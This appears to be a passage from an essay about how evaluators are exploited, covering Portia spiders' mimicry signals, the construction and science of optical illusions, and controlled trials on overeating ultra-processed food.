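The zoologists Robert Jackson and Stimson Wilcox built a computer system to record signals on webs and play them back. In *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (1993), they concluded from observations and experiments that *Portia* first sends out a wide range of signals, then narrows them according to how the web's resident reacts. *Portia* may feel the reaction through the silk, see the resident move, or both.

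The reaction *Portia* needs from its victim depends on how dangerous the victim is. Jackson, in *What is that Spider Thinking?* (1995), explains that *Portia* can let a weak resident come running, as it would to an insect. A large, powerful spider that did the same might kill *Portia*, so *Portia* uses signals that draw it in slowly. Alternatively, *Portia* repeats one monotonous signal, which seems to keep the resident calm while *Portia* walks up to it. Jackson attributes the calm to habituation, a simple form of learning in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens.

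*Portia* also uses signals to turn its victim around. Pholcids are web-builders with very long legs, and one that feels a touch on a leg may wrap *Portia* up and eat it. By trial and error, *Portia* can coax the pholcid into a position that leaves a clear path to its body. The best signal is therefore often one that produces a particular movement. A signal that produced the highest possible V could be fatal to *Portia*.

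### Ready-made signals

*Portia* has signals for some common prey that it uses as soon as it recognises the species, without trial and error. Jackson expected a brain the size of a pinhead to hold only a few of these signals, but his group kept finding more, and by 1995 the count was between ten and twenty. One Australian species of *Portia*, for example, lures females of another jumping spider species out of their nests by imitating the males' courtship signals.

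A ready-made signal is often only enough to start the hunt. If the resident spider begins to approach and then loses interest, or comes too fast, *Portia* switches to trial and error. According to Jackson, web spiders probably also interpret a vibration differently depending on their sex, age, experience and hunger, so one fixed signal per species would often fail.

Some of *Portia*'s ready-made signals vary between populations. At Los Baños, a lowland rainforest site in the Philippines, *Portia* often meets a spitting spider that can fire sticky gum up to ten body lengths. *Portia* from Los Baños pluck the spitting spider's web softly with their palps, which makes it wander in the open. They avoid stronger signals that might provoke an attack, then approach from behind. *Portia* from Sagada, a mountain site without spitting spiders, do not use this tactic consistently. All the *Portia* in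 the comparison came from laboratory stock and had never met a spitting spider, so the difference must be inherited.

### Leaping or swimming

When *Portia* repeats a signal after the resident has moved, it may be responding to the movement, or it may have been about to repeat the signal anyway. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by deciding which action succeeds. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments that did this with a task unrelated to webs.

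Each spider stood on a small island in a tray of water, with a ring of dry land around it. It could leave by leaping partway and swimming the rest, or by swimming all the way. The researchers had chosen at random which method would work. Using a plastic scoop, they made waves that helped the spider across if it used that method and pushed it back if it used the other. Spiders that reached the ring usually used the same method for the next stretch of water, while those that failed usually switched. Since the method that worked was random, the outcome must have affected the next choice.

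This is good evidence that the spiders learn from feedback, but the behaviour requires little learning. A spider can follow the rule "repeat a success, change after a failure" by remembering only its last action and whether it worked.

Spiders seem to use the same rule for both escape and deception. Of nine related species given the task, the seven that work out web signals by trial and error solved it. There was no evidence that the other two, which are not known to imitate prey on webs, could do so. Two species are too few to establish a pattern, but a comparison within *Portia* also suggests a link. Spiders from Los Baños, where the prey is more varied, rely more on trial and error for web signals than spiders from Sagada do. *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem* found the same difference when the spiders had to escape from the island. Those from Sagada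 made little use of trial and error even when their first choice always failed and they had repeated chances to try again.

### When a failed signal is dangerous

Most failed signals do *Portia* no harm, but a few end the hunt. Suppose that each new signal has a 5 per cent chance of producing a useful response, a 1 per cent chance of alarming the resident, and otherwise no effect. A spider that keeps trying has a 5/(5 + 1), or 83 per cent, chance of finding a useful signal before it alarms the resident. If the chance of alarm is also 5 per cent, the probability of success falls to 50 per cent, however long the spider keeps trying, because every extra try carries both chances.

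A good first signal helps most against the more dangerous prey. If the first signal works half the time and is no riskier than the others, the probability of success rises from 83 to 91 per cent against the less dangerous prey, and from 50 to about 73 per cent against the more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but they show why an animal that can search by trial and error would still benefit from inheriting a few signals.

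*Portia* easily alarms *Argiope appensa*, which builds its webs on tree trunks in Queensland. *Argiope* is so sensitive to foreign contact that *Portia* rarely has time to start signalling. If the intruder doesn't seem to be an insect, *Argiope* flexes its legs rapidly and shakes the web until *Portia* leaves or falls off. Jackson and Wilcox noticed that *Portia* would look at such a web, walk away, and reappear much later on a vine above it. From there it lowered itself on its own silk, without touching the web or sending a deceptive signal, and swung in to attack.

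*Portia* can also hide the faint vibrations of its steps. *Spiderweb smokescreens* reports that four species moved further across a web while wind or a magnet was shaking it than while it was still. When there is no wind, *Portia* sometimes masks its steps by shaking the web as it walks. Jackson adds that it does this when stalking spiders but not when approaching trapped insects or egg sacs, which will not respond to its steps.

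Despite these dangers, *Portia* catches almost every kind of web-building spider from about a tenth of its size to twice its size. This is good evidence that working signals are common among those *Portia* can make, or that it inherits a tendency to try promising ones first, because a blind search through thousands of combinations would take too long if only a few worked. The search is probably easier because trapped insects struggle in many different ways, and a web spider that responded to only one exact pattern would miss most of its meals.

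### How much thinking the search requires

The detours around *Argiope* suggest that *Portia* can also plan. In an experiment that Cross and colleagues describe, a spider on top of a tower could see two boxes, one containing dead prey spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down and walk away from it to the start of the correct walkway. The researchers emptied both boxes once the spider had left the tower, so it could not check its choice by looking again. Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 chose the correct one. Each did the test once, without training.

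An earlier experiment tested whether a simple rule could explain such choices. In 1979 the biologist David Hill had proposed that a jumping spider with no straight path to its prey heads for objects that bring it closer. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested 624 spiders on twelve layouts, some of which required them to walk away from the prey and past the start of the wrong route. Spiders that chose a route usually chose the right one, and Hill's rule cannot explain this in the layouts where they first had to walk away. Many spiders chose neither route, so the success rate describes only those that attempted a detour. Between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m., only 5 of 64 spiders reached the start of either route.

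Spiders that took the wrong route were also more likely to give up before they could see that it led nowhere, most often at the top of the first pole. They must have retained something about where the prey was, but their method of choosing a route could still be fairly simple. A spider could follow the walkway back from the prey with its eyes, remember where the walkway met the ground, and go there, without having to imagine itself walking both routes.

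*Portia* seems to remember some information about its prey. In another experiment, a shutter hid a lure for 90 seconds just before the spider could attack. Fewer spiders attacked if the lure was a different species or colour when the shutter rose, but changing the direction it faced made no detectable difference.

Cross and colleagues interpret these results using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between Skinnerian creatures, which act and keep whatever works, and Popperian creatures, which work out a solution before they act. They argue that *Portia* is Popperian, and its detours support this. But the evidence about its signals fits the Skinnerian description, because *Portia* tests them on the live victim. If it could test signals on a mental model of the victim, it would have less need to risk alarming the real one.

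Others are more cautious about the planning. *Extended spider cognition* says only that spiders "behave as if planning routes in advance". *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* argues that researchers should base their starting assumption on what they know of an animal's life and not always assume the simplest mechanism. *Portia* hunts varied prey in scattered places, and jumping spiders have a relatively large brain region for learning and memory, so complex cognition would be unsurprising. Even Jackson, who would probably say that *Portia* thinks, grants that it is easy to imagine a mindless robot that uses trial and error.

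Whichever side is right about the detours, the search for signals does not require a large brain. Much larger spiders are estimated to have tens of thousands of neurons, compared with about 85 billion in a human brain. *Portia* instead has a large set of signals, a victim that reacts at once, and a good chance of surviving its mistakes.

### Inherited lures

Bolas spiders also lure their prey, but with a scent that evolved through natural selection. A bolas spider hangs from a thread and swings a drop of glue on a line at passing moths. It gives off many of the chemicals that female moths use to attract males, in similar proportions. According to Rubin and Kawahara, about 90 per cent of the moths these spiders catch are males of the species whose scent they imitate. The scent would be useless without good glue, because moths' loose scales come off on ordinary webs and let them escape. *Behavior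 and Bioadhesives* describes how the spiders' glue evolved to overcome this defence.

The spiders change the proportions of chemicals in their scent during the night and so catch males of different moth species. A spider could do this on an inherited schedule, without any feedback from the moths. But such a spider could not invent a new blend if a moth with an unfamiliar scent became common. Its lineage would have to evolve one, much as orchids evolved theirs.

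Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* have several inherited signals and choose among them. In many other fireflies, males flash a pattern particular to their species as they fly, and a female on the ground answers with a flash after a particular delay. A *Photuris* female can give the same answer and eat the male it attracts. In 1975 the entomologist James Lloyd reported that females of one species, *Photuris versicolor*, answered males of several other species and adjusted their replies to each. The male's flashes identify his species before the female has to signal, so she can pick a suitable reply without trying several on him. She also loses little if the reply is wrong, since he will usually just fly on.

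## Optical illusions and objects built to produce them

Most optical illusions bring their makers little beyond other people's surprise, whereas the bolas spider and the *Photuris* firefly eat the animals they deceive. Here V is what a viewer perceives, such as the length of a line, the speed of a pattern or the shape of a room, and U is that quantity as an instrument would measure it.

The image in a person's eye doesn't fully determine what they are looking at. A small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image, and a faint moving pattern gives only a rough idea of its speed. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz held that people see their best guess about the world, based on sensory information and past experience. On this account, which is now the main one, an illusion is a by-product of guessing in a way that suits most scenes but fails on an unusual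 one.

### Why faint patterns seem slow

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned Helmholtz's idea into a calculation. They assumed that visual measurements of motion are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The second assumption is a prior, a belief about what is likely before seeing any evidence, and they modelled it as a bell curve centred on zero speed.

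Let m be the measured speed, σ the standard deviation of the noise and σp the standard deviation of the prior. For movement along a line, the best estimate is:

v* = m × σp² / (σp² + σ²)

Suppose m is 10 and σp is 5. If the noise is 2, the estimate is 10 × 25/29, or about 8.6. If the noise is 5, it is 10 × 25/50, or 5. The noisier the measurement, the more the prior pulls the estimate towards zero. In the model, noise is inversely proportional to the pattern's contrast, so it would rise from 2 to 5 if the contrast fell to 40 per cent of its original value.

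When people compare two striped patterns moving at the same speed, the one with lower contrast consistently looks slower. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

The same model explains why a thin rhombus moving horizontally seems to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both. Away from its ends, a straight edge shows only the part of its motion at right angles to the edge. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so a slow diagonal movement fits them almost as well as the true, faster one. At low contrast, the preference for slow movement leads people to see the diagonal one.

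Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses ranging from thin to fat, and the model's predictions closely matched the directions these people reported. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σp, which the researchers set by hand for each experiment. This makes the close fit weaker evidence for the model, although changing the number a hundredfold did not alter the pattern of errors the model predicted. The researchers had no direct evidence that people's expectations follow a bell curve centred on zero. The simple version of the model also mispredicts exactly how perceived speed depends on contrast, and needs a correction for how strong a contrast looks to people.

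The vision scientist Wilson Geisler noted in a commentary on this work that researchers had usually attributed such illusions to imprecise neural machinery. Such explanations still work well for some illusions. *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013) uses filters that respond to movement in one direction to explain why a pattern can seem to move backwards if its contrast reverses at every step.

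The two accounts are partly compatible, because filters like these could carry out the calculation that Weiss and colleagues propose. But the accounts imply different ways to search for new illusions. If perception is good guesswork, the search should focus on weak evidence and improbable scenes. A bright, clear pattern may also produce an error if the visual machinery has quirks, and only testing or a detailed model of that machinery will reveal it.

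### Does everyone see the Müller-Lyer illusion?

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer drew two equal lines, one ending in arrowheads and the other in fins that spread outwards. The line with arrowheads looks shorter. In one experiment it had to be 28 per cent longer than the other before people judged the two equal.

The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in the 1960s that people read the fins as corners in depth. Spreading fins resemble the far corner of a room, and arrowheads the near corner of a building, so in his account the visual system enlarges the line that seems further away. Other explanations involve averaging over the whole figure, blurring in early vision, or eye movements. According to *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025), researchers increasingly suspect that several mechanisms produce the illusion.

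Gregory's proposal suggested that people who grew up without rectangular rooms and buildings might not see the Müller-Lyer illusion. Marshall Segall and colleagues had tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world, and published their full results in 1966. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, showed a large effect, while San foragers in southern Africa showed almost none. Segall's team attributed the difference to carpentry, which surrounds some people with straight edges and right angles. If they were right, an illusion that works well in one society may not work in another.

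Amir and Firestone argue that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines choose the line whose end fins spread outward, even though they grew up in a tank of gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys also see the illusion, but a study of pet dogs found no sign of it. The illusion persists when semicircles replace the fins, and even when nine dots replace the whole figure. It also occurs in touch, including in people blind from birth.

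In 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues reported on nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye of each child, and the researchers tested them soon after the eyepatch came off, about two days after surgery. All nine chose the line with spreading fins on every version of the figure.

Critics of this study, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, point to its small sample, its crude measure and uncertainty about how much the children had seen earlier in life. Nine children guessing at random would all choose a given line only once in 512 times, so the small sample is less of a problem than it seems. Some of the children could probably tell light from dark before surgery, but that is far less visual experience than any villager in Segall's study had.

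Segall's data are also weaker than their fame suggests. The researchers discarded respondents whose answers looked confused, which removed more than half the sample in some groups. They excluded, for example, people who chose the line with spreading fins every time, although someone who saw a very strong illusion would do the same. With everyone included, the Zulu sample would have been closer to the Western ones. One tester admitted feeling an impulse to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

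Carpentry also explains the results poorly. According to Amir and Firestone's reading of the original site descriptions, 14 of the 16 groups lived among plainly rectangular structures. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows but were among the three groups least susceptible to the illusion. In India in 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers had found that the illusion was strongest among forest-dwelling Uralis and Sholagas, and weaker among his English participants.

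The case against a cultural origin for the Müller-Lyer illusion is strong, but culture could still change the illusion's strength. Amir and Firestone mainly dispute the claim that experience creates the illusion, and bad data from 16 groups cannot show that the groups are alike. Researchers have since tested more illusions than earlier work had, comparing city-dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences, for example in the café wall illusion, in which staggered tiles make parallel lines look tilted. However, PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes a test of 22 illusions on groups matched for social and economic status, which found no evidence that being able to read matters. A designer can therefore expect the Müller-Lyer figure to work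 on nearly anyone, but should test other illusions on their intended viewers.

### The Ames room

The Müller-Lyer lines cast images of equal length, so the eye receives enough information to judge them correctly, but it does not receive enough to judge an Ames room correctly. The American vision researcher Adelbert Ames Jr. built the first of these rooms in 1935. A viewer looks through a peephole with one eye and sees what looks like an ordinary rectangular room, in which a person walking from one corner to another seems to grow or shrink.

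Myrov, Gorina and colleagues, in *Understanding the geometrical properties of an Ames room and controlling it systematically*, worked out the geometry of one of Ames's originals. The room looks like a cube about 108 centimetres across. To get the real room from this imaginary one, take each point and move it along the viewer's line of sight until its distance has changed by the factor

s = d / (d + X tan θ)

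where d is the depth of the imaginary room, X is how far the point lies to the right of centre, and θ is the slant of the real far wall, 33.7 degrees. The tangent of this angle is two thirds. At the left wall X is −54, so s is 108/(108 − 36), or 1.5. At the right wall s is 108/(108 + 36), or 0.75. The left wall is therefore twice as large as the right one and twice as far away. Two identical dolls in the far corners cast images that differ in height by a factor of two, but the corners seem equally distant, so one doll looks twice as tall as the other.

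Moving a point along a line of sight does not change its place in the image, so the real room and the imaginary rectangular one look identical through the peephole. A motionless eye could not tell them apart, however sharp it was. The viewer can only choose the likelier room, which is the rectangular one because nearly all rooms are rectangular.

Ames could thus calculate most of the exploit in advance from the laws of projection, which are known exactly, and one correct guess about what viewers prefer. Builders still had to adjust details by trial, since stray cues can reveal the real shape. According to Myrov and colleagues, many later "Ames rooms" have the wrong geometry. One, used in a 1974 comparison of cultures, could not have produced the image of a rectangular room from any position, so people who resisted the illusion may simply have noticed the mismatch.

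### Sugihara's impossible solids

In 1980 the Japanese mathematician Kokichi Sugihara wrote a program to recover solid objects from line drawings. He tested it on drawings of impossible objects, such as M. C. Escher's endless staircase, and expected it to reject them (*The Illusion Machine That Teaches Us How We See*, Nautilus, 2014). But it returned a solid that could be built for some of the drawings.

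The program treats a drawing as a set of equations. The drawing fixes the direction of each corner from the eye but not its distance, and three unknown numbers describe the plane of each face. Each corner of each face gives one equation. A drawing of a box that shows three faces has seven corners, so the unknowns are seven distances and nine plane numbers, 16 in total. The three faces have four corners each, which gives 12 equations and leaves four numbers free. Countless skewed solids therefore match the drawing, but a person looking at it sees a box with square corners.

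Sugihara suspected that people choose the solid with the most right angles. When he had the program choose by that rule, it usually picked the solid that people see, so the rule gave him a simple surrogate model of a human viewer. For one illusion, in which a straight rod passes through a folded ladder in a seemingly impossible way, he picked the solid that differed most from what people would see. For another, which won the Best Illusion of the Year Contest in 2010, he had the program find ramps on which balls would appear to roll uphill.

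By 2014 Sugihara had created and built more than 100 illusions. That count excludes his failures, and most of the impossible drawings he devised failed because they correspond to no solid. But a failed drawing took only some computing time, and he could discard it before cutting any paper.

His later "ambiguous cylinders" look like one shape directly and another in a mirror. Sugihara (2018), in *Topology-Disturbing Objects*, explains the method. Choose two outlines, a(x) and b(x), that the rim should seem to have from the front and from the back, with both viewers looking down at the same angle θ. The rim must lie where the two lines of sight cross, and solving for that point gives:

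y = (a + b)/2 and z = (a − b) tan θ / 2

Here y is the rim's position from front to back and z is its height. Suppose one outline is a circle of radius 1 and the other is a square standing on its corner inside it. At x = 0.6, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4. If θ is 45 degrees, the rim lies at y = 0.6 and rises to 0.2. The whole rim rises and falls, but the wall below it has the same height all round, so viewers take the object for a cylinder with a flat top. Sugihara also proves which more complicated pairs of drawings his method can realise. He divides each drawing into curves that run from left to right. The two drawings must have the same number of curves, and each matching pair must span the same width.

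These objects depend on control over where the viewer stands. In *Family Tree of Impossible Objects Created by Optical Illusions*, Sugihara (2020) names two sources of ambiguity that make them possible: the freedom to choose the viewpoint and the lack of depth in an image.

### Illusions that an algorithm evolved

Sugihara's equations do not help with illusions of motion, because no one has an exact theory of why some still pictures seem to move. The strongest known example, Rotating Snakes by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a set of coloured discs that appear to turn. People usually create such pictures by trial and error.

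Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021), in *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, automated the search for motion illusions. They used a neural network trained to predict the next frame of video filmed at an amusement park. An earlier study had found that the network predicts rotation when shown Rotating Snakes, but no motion when shown a version with swapped colours, in which people see no motion either. The new system shows the network one still image twenty times. The correct prediction is the same image again, so any movement in the prediction counts as an illusion.

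An evolutionary algorithm generates the images by drawing patterns on rings, scoring them, and mutating the best in each of five groups of ten. The researchers first found that a large predicted movement was a poor guide to what people see. The network predicted movement in some images that looked still to them and to others they asked. They adjusted the score by hand until it favoured many movements in well-aligned directions, and stopped each run when an image scored above 0.8 out of 1.

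They then showed ten images to 293 people. Six were new images, chosen because they were the first to pass the threshold and not because they looked best. The others were a control, an accidental copy of a known illusion, and two illusions made by people.

| Images | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotating Snakes | Strongest by far |
| Two new black-and-white images, rotating | Most people saw some motion; stronger than a classic illusion from 1979 |
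| Two new black-and-white images, expanding or shrinking | Weaker than the rotating pair |
| Two new colour images | Typical rating of zero, though about a third of people saw some motion |
| Copy of a known illusion | Typical rating of zero |
| Control | No motion |

Two of the six new images worked on most viewers, two had a weaker effect and two failed on most people, although all six had scored about equally well on the network. People also often saw rotation where the network had predicted expansion. Sinapayen and Watanabe do not say how many images the algorithm tried, but each generation contained 50, so even 20 generations would have produced 1,000 images to score, too many to test carefully on people. The network made the search practical, but it optimised the images for something that only partly matches human vision.

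The experiment does show that exploits of a network trained only to predict video can also work on human viewers, even when they can look for as long as they like. Other researchers have used image-generating networks to make colour illusions, and pictures that show a different object when turned upside down.

### What exposes an illusion

Knowing about an illusion rarely removes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the Müller-Lyer figure to argue that vision is largely independent of beliefs, since someone who has just measured the two lines and found them equal still sees one as longer. Sugihara (2016), in *Ambiguous Cylinder Illusion*, says that knowing about the illusion doesn't remove it for his cylinders either, and that their true shape is hard to grasp even while the object turns in front of the viewer.

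Other illusions weaken when the viewer can move. In 1986 the psychologists William Gehringer and Edward Engel asked people to match the sizes of discs in the two far corners of an Ames room. A complete illusion would have produced an error of 30 millimetres. The average error was 21.6 millimetres when people used one eye and had their heads fixed. It fell to 7 millimetres when they used both eyes and could move their heads freely, and to 2.6 millimetres when they could walk about.

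Gehringer and Engel were testing a claim by the psychologist James Gibson, who argued in 1979 that such a room can deceive only a single eye at a fixed peephole, and that this is not a fair test of vision. His follower Sverker Runeson added that a room like this exists only if someone designs and builds it, so vision has not needed a defence against it. This resembles Staddon's explanation of the gull's preference for giant eggs. Runeson's argument explains well why the weakness exists, but viewers can still be deceived when someone else controls their position, as in a cinema. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes how film-makers use the same trick for special effects.

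The check also has to suit the illusion. Touching the walls of an Ames room would reveal their slant, but tracing the Müller-Lyer figure with a finger would not help. Blindfolded people who felt raised versions of the lines misjudged their lengths by 30 per cent, about as much as people who looked at them. Measuring the lines with a ruler works because the illusion does not affect the measurement.

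Once people have checked, they can act correctly while still seeing the illusion. A carpenter who knows that the lines are equal will cut two equal boards. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that a person must first recognise the misleading pattern and then recall what to do about it. Drivers in fog may fail at the first step because they have no sign that their sense of speed has changed, and so may not think to look at the speedometer.

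### Whether an exploit needs someone to profit

An illusion can be an exploit even if nobody gains from it, because whether an input misleads an evaluator does not depend on who benefits. An Ames room misleads science museum visitors and cinema audiences in the same way, although only the film-maker sells the result. Profit matters more for how long people keep searching for stronger illusions. An illusion-maker may stop after winning a prize, while selection can keep refining an orchid's mimicry over generations. The weakness of most illusions may therefore reflect how little effort has gone into strengthening them as much as the limits of human vision.

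A more serious objection follows from the work of Weiss and colleagues. If a perception is the best possible guess from the evidence, the evaluator has responded as it should, and there is nothing to exploit. But the guess is best only on average, over the speeds that the prior describes. When the noise and the prior both have a standard deviation of 5, the average squared error of the guess is 12.5, half the 25 from using the raw measurement. For objects moving at a speed of 10, however, the guess's average squared error rises to 31.25, while the raw measurement's stays at 25. Someone who controls the display can exploit this by showing only such speeds.

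## Foods engineered to be eaten in excess

A food company earns more each time someone buys another packet, whereas illusion-makers earn little by strengthening an illusion. The company can test recipes on thousands of people and keep the ones that sell. Here V is how much energy a person eats, and U is the benefit of eating that much. Pleasure is part of the benefit, so eating cake for its taste need not be a mistake. A food exploits people if it leads them to eat more than they would on reflection. Researchers cannot easily measure what people would choose on reflection, so they count calories (kilocalories, as on food labels) and weigh the participants.

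Most of the evidence concerns ultra-processed food, the most industrial of the four groups in the Nova system, which sorts foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. Ultra-processed foods include sweets, ready meals, mass-produced bread and many breakfast cereals. Americans get 55 per cent of their calories from these foods, according to *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* (Dolan, 2026).

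### How people evaluate food

Taste is the quickest test of a food. People are born liking sweetness, which in nature usually indicates sugar, and disliking bitterness, which often indicates poison.

A slower evaluation follows the meal. As nutrients cross the wall of the small intestine, sensors there send signals to the brain's reward circuits. Over repeated meals, people come to like flavours that are followed by energy. Dolan describes a 2017 experiment with sweetened drinks in which people whose bodies responded more strongly to a drink came to like its flavour more. A company can therefore sell a flavour that nobody was born liking, because people will learn to like it from the calories in the product.

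Signals from the stomach and gut also prompt people to stop eating, but these signals arrive late. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here’s what he eats in a day* (2025), the nutrition researcher Kevin Hall suggests that people who eat quickly may already have eaten too much by the time their gut signals that they are full.

### How companies search

The American market researcher Howard Moskowitz popularised the term "bliss point" for the amount of sugar, salt or fat that people like best. Liking rises with sweetness up to a point and then falls, whereas gulls keep preferring larger eggs. A company can find the peak by asking people to rate a few versions of a product and fitting a curve to the ratings.

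Suppose tasters give a drink 50 points out of 100 when it contains 6 per cent sugar, 70 points at 10 per cent and 60 points at 14 per cent. If s is the percentage of sugar and u = (s − 10)/4, the curve through these ratings is:

L = 70 + 5u − 15u²

The curve peaks at u = 1/6, which is 10.7 per cent sugar, a level nobody has tasted. The method saves more work when several ingredients vary at once. Three ingredients at five levels each give 125 possible recipes. A curved surface of this kind has only ten unknown numbers, so about fifteen well-chosen recipes are enough to estimate it.

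In 2013, the journalist Michael Moss described a real search of this kind. Moskowitz's firm prepared 61 recipes for a new flavour of Dr Pepper and ran 3,904 tastings in four American cities. The results indicated that the company could use less flavouring without making the drink less popular, because liking changes little near its peak. Moss also reported that the snack maker Frito-Lay used a $40,000 machine that simulated chewing to find the pressure at which a crisp should snap.

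The fitted curve is a surrogate model of the tasters, who in turn stand in for customers. Tasters can be a very poor guide to how customers will react. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with a sweeter one that had done well in nearly 200,000 taste tests, but customers protested and the company brought the old recipe back after 79 days. Companies can use sales data to correct such mistakes, by withdrawing products that people do not buy again. But low prices, long shelf life and good advertising also increase sales, so a product can succeed without being unusually well liked.

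Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026), in *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, compare this work with the methods tobacco companies used to optimise cigarettes. They argue that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with minimally processed fruit or vegetables.

### Five hundred extra calories a day

To test whether the food itself makes people overeat, researchers have to remove the influence of price, brand and advertising. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) did this by keeping 20 adults in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. Both diets offered nearly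 the same calories, carbohydrate, fat and fibre.

People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost the same amount on the other diet. The calorie gap narrowed slightly, to 459 a day in the second week of each diet, so two weeks is too short to show where it would settle.

All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, while protein intake stayed almost the same. If people keep eating until they have had enough protein, a diet with slightly less protein will lead them to eat more of everything else. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

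A Japanese team led by Shoko Hamano published a similar trial in 2024. Nine overweight men completed one week on each diet. They gained weight on both, but on the ultra-processed diet they ate about 814 more calories a day and gained 1.1 kilograms more. With so few people, the true difference in weight gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.0 kilograms.

The effect was smaller when the ultra-processed food was healthier. Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) delivered food to the homes of 55 overweight hospital staff in England for the UPDATE trial, reported in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*. The minimally processed and ultra-processed diets both followed British dietary guidelines and lasted eight weeks. Among the 50 people in the main analysis, weight fell by 2.06 per cent on the minimally processed diet and 1.05 per cent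 on the ultra-processed one.

Participants had been getting about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food before the trial, so on the ultra-processed diet they lost weight by switching to better ultra-processed food. They rated the flavour of the minimally processed diet lower and were less satisfied with its delivery and preparation. Ten people withdrew while on that diet, and nobody withdrew while on the ultra-processed one. Some of the extra weight loss on the minimally processed diet may therefore reflect less appealing or less convenient meals. This would still be an effect of the food, but it would not require anything unusual about ultra-processing.

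Intake does not rise in every trial. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes one in which 43 young men spent three weeks on each diet at home. Their energy intake did not differ significantly between the diets, and their weight fell on the minimally processed diet but did not change significantly on the other. This result is weaker than those from the hospital wards because the trial had no objective measure of what the men ate.

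### Density, speed and taste

The two diets in Hall's first trial had equal calories per gram overall, but the solid food in the ultra-processed diet had about 85 per cent more calories per gram than that in the other diet. Drinks made up the difference, because ultra-processed food contains little fibre and the researchers added it by dissolving it in drinks. Drinks do little to make people feel full, so the difference in the solid food could matter a great deal.

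Dividing average energy intake by the average energy density of what people consumed gives about 2.2 kilograms of food and drink a day on the ultra-processed diet and 2.3 on the unprocessed one. The ultra-processed diet contained more calories per gram, and people did not reduce their portions enough to compensate.

Hall's next trial varied energy density separately from palatability, with each person eating four diets for a week each. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from the first 18 of 36 people. In the table, "hyper-palatable" means that a food combines certain nutrients in large amounts, whatever people think of its taste. The last column is approximate.

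| Diet | Calories from hyper-palatable food | Calories per gram, excluding drinks | Extra calories eaten per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low density | 55% | 1.01 | 170 |
| Ultra-processed, high density | 56% | 1.90 | 800 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyper-palatable food | 74% | 1.95 | 1,000 |

Doubling the energy density added about 630 calories a day, while adding hyper-palatable food added about 200, which was not quite statistically significant. The researchers raised the share of hyper-palatable food by only 18 percentage points, so a larger change in palatability might have had a larger effect. Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people did not seem to overeat ultra-processed food once it matched the minimally processed diet in both energy density and hyper-palatable food. The remaining difference of 170 calories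 could be due to chance, but 18 people are too few to rule out an effect of that size.

Eating faster can also add calories. If a person would feel full after N calories but the signal arrives d minutes late, someone eating r calories a minute will consume N + rd calories. In Hall's first trial, people ate 17 calories a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet. With a ten-minute delay, that difference would add 170 calories to each meal, or 510 a day over three meals. The ten-minute figure is invented, so the close match with 508 is not evidence, but the calculation shows that a short delay could produce an effect of this size.

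Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, directly tested whether eating speed affects how much people eat. They gave 41 people in the Netherlands two diets for two weeks each, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed. One consisted of foods whose texture makes them quick to eat, the other of foods that take longer to chew. People liked the diets equally but ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slower one. The gap did not shrink over the two weeks, and most people did not guess what the researchers were testing.

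The slow diet also had less fat (22 per cent of calories, against 33 per cent in the fast diet). Adjusting for this reduced the difference to about 310 calories, so texture probably explains most of the difference. *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake* likewise reports that people in an 11-day trial did not eat more later to compensate for having eaten less.

Eating speed cannot be the whole explanation, because people in Hall's second trial ate the four diets at about the same speed. Energy density and speed probably work together, since either can increase the calories a person swallows before feeling full. However, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a further analysis of the meals from Hall's first trial, reports that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, so intake does not have to keep rising with density.

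Companies may not have intended these effects. Hall explains that manufacturers remove water to stop bacteria growing and make food last longer, which also concentrates the calories. If calorie density is the main cause, an important part of the exploit may be a side effect of extending shelf life.

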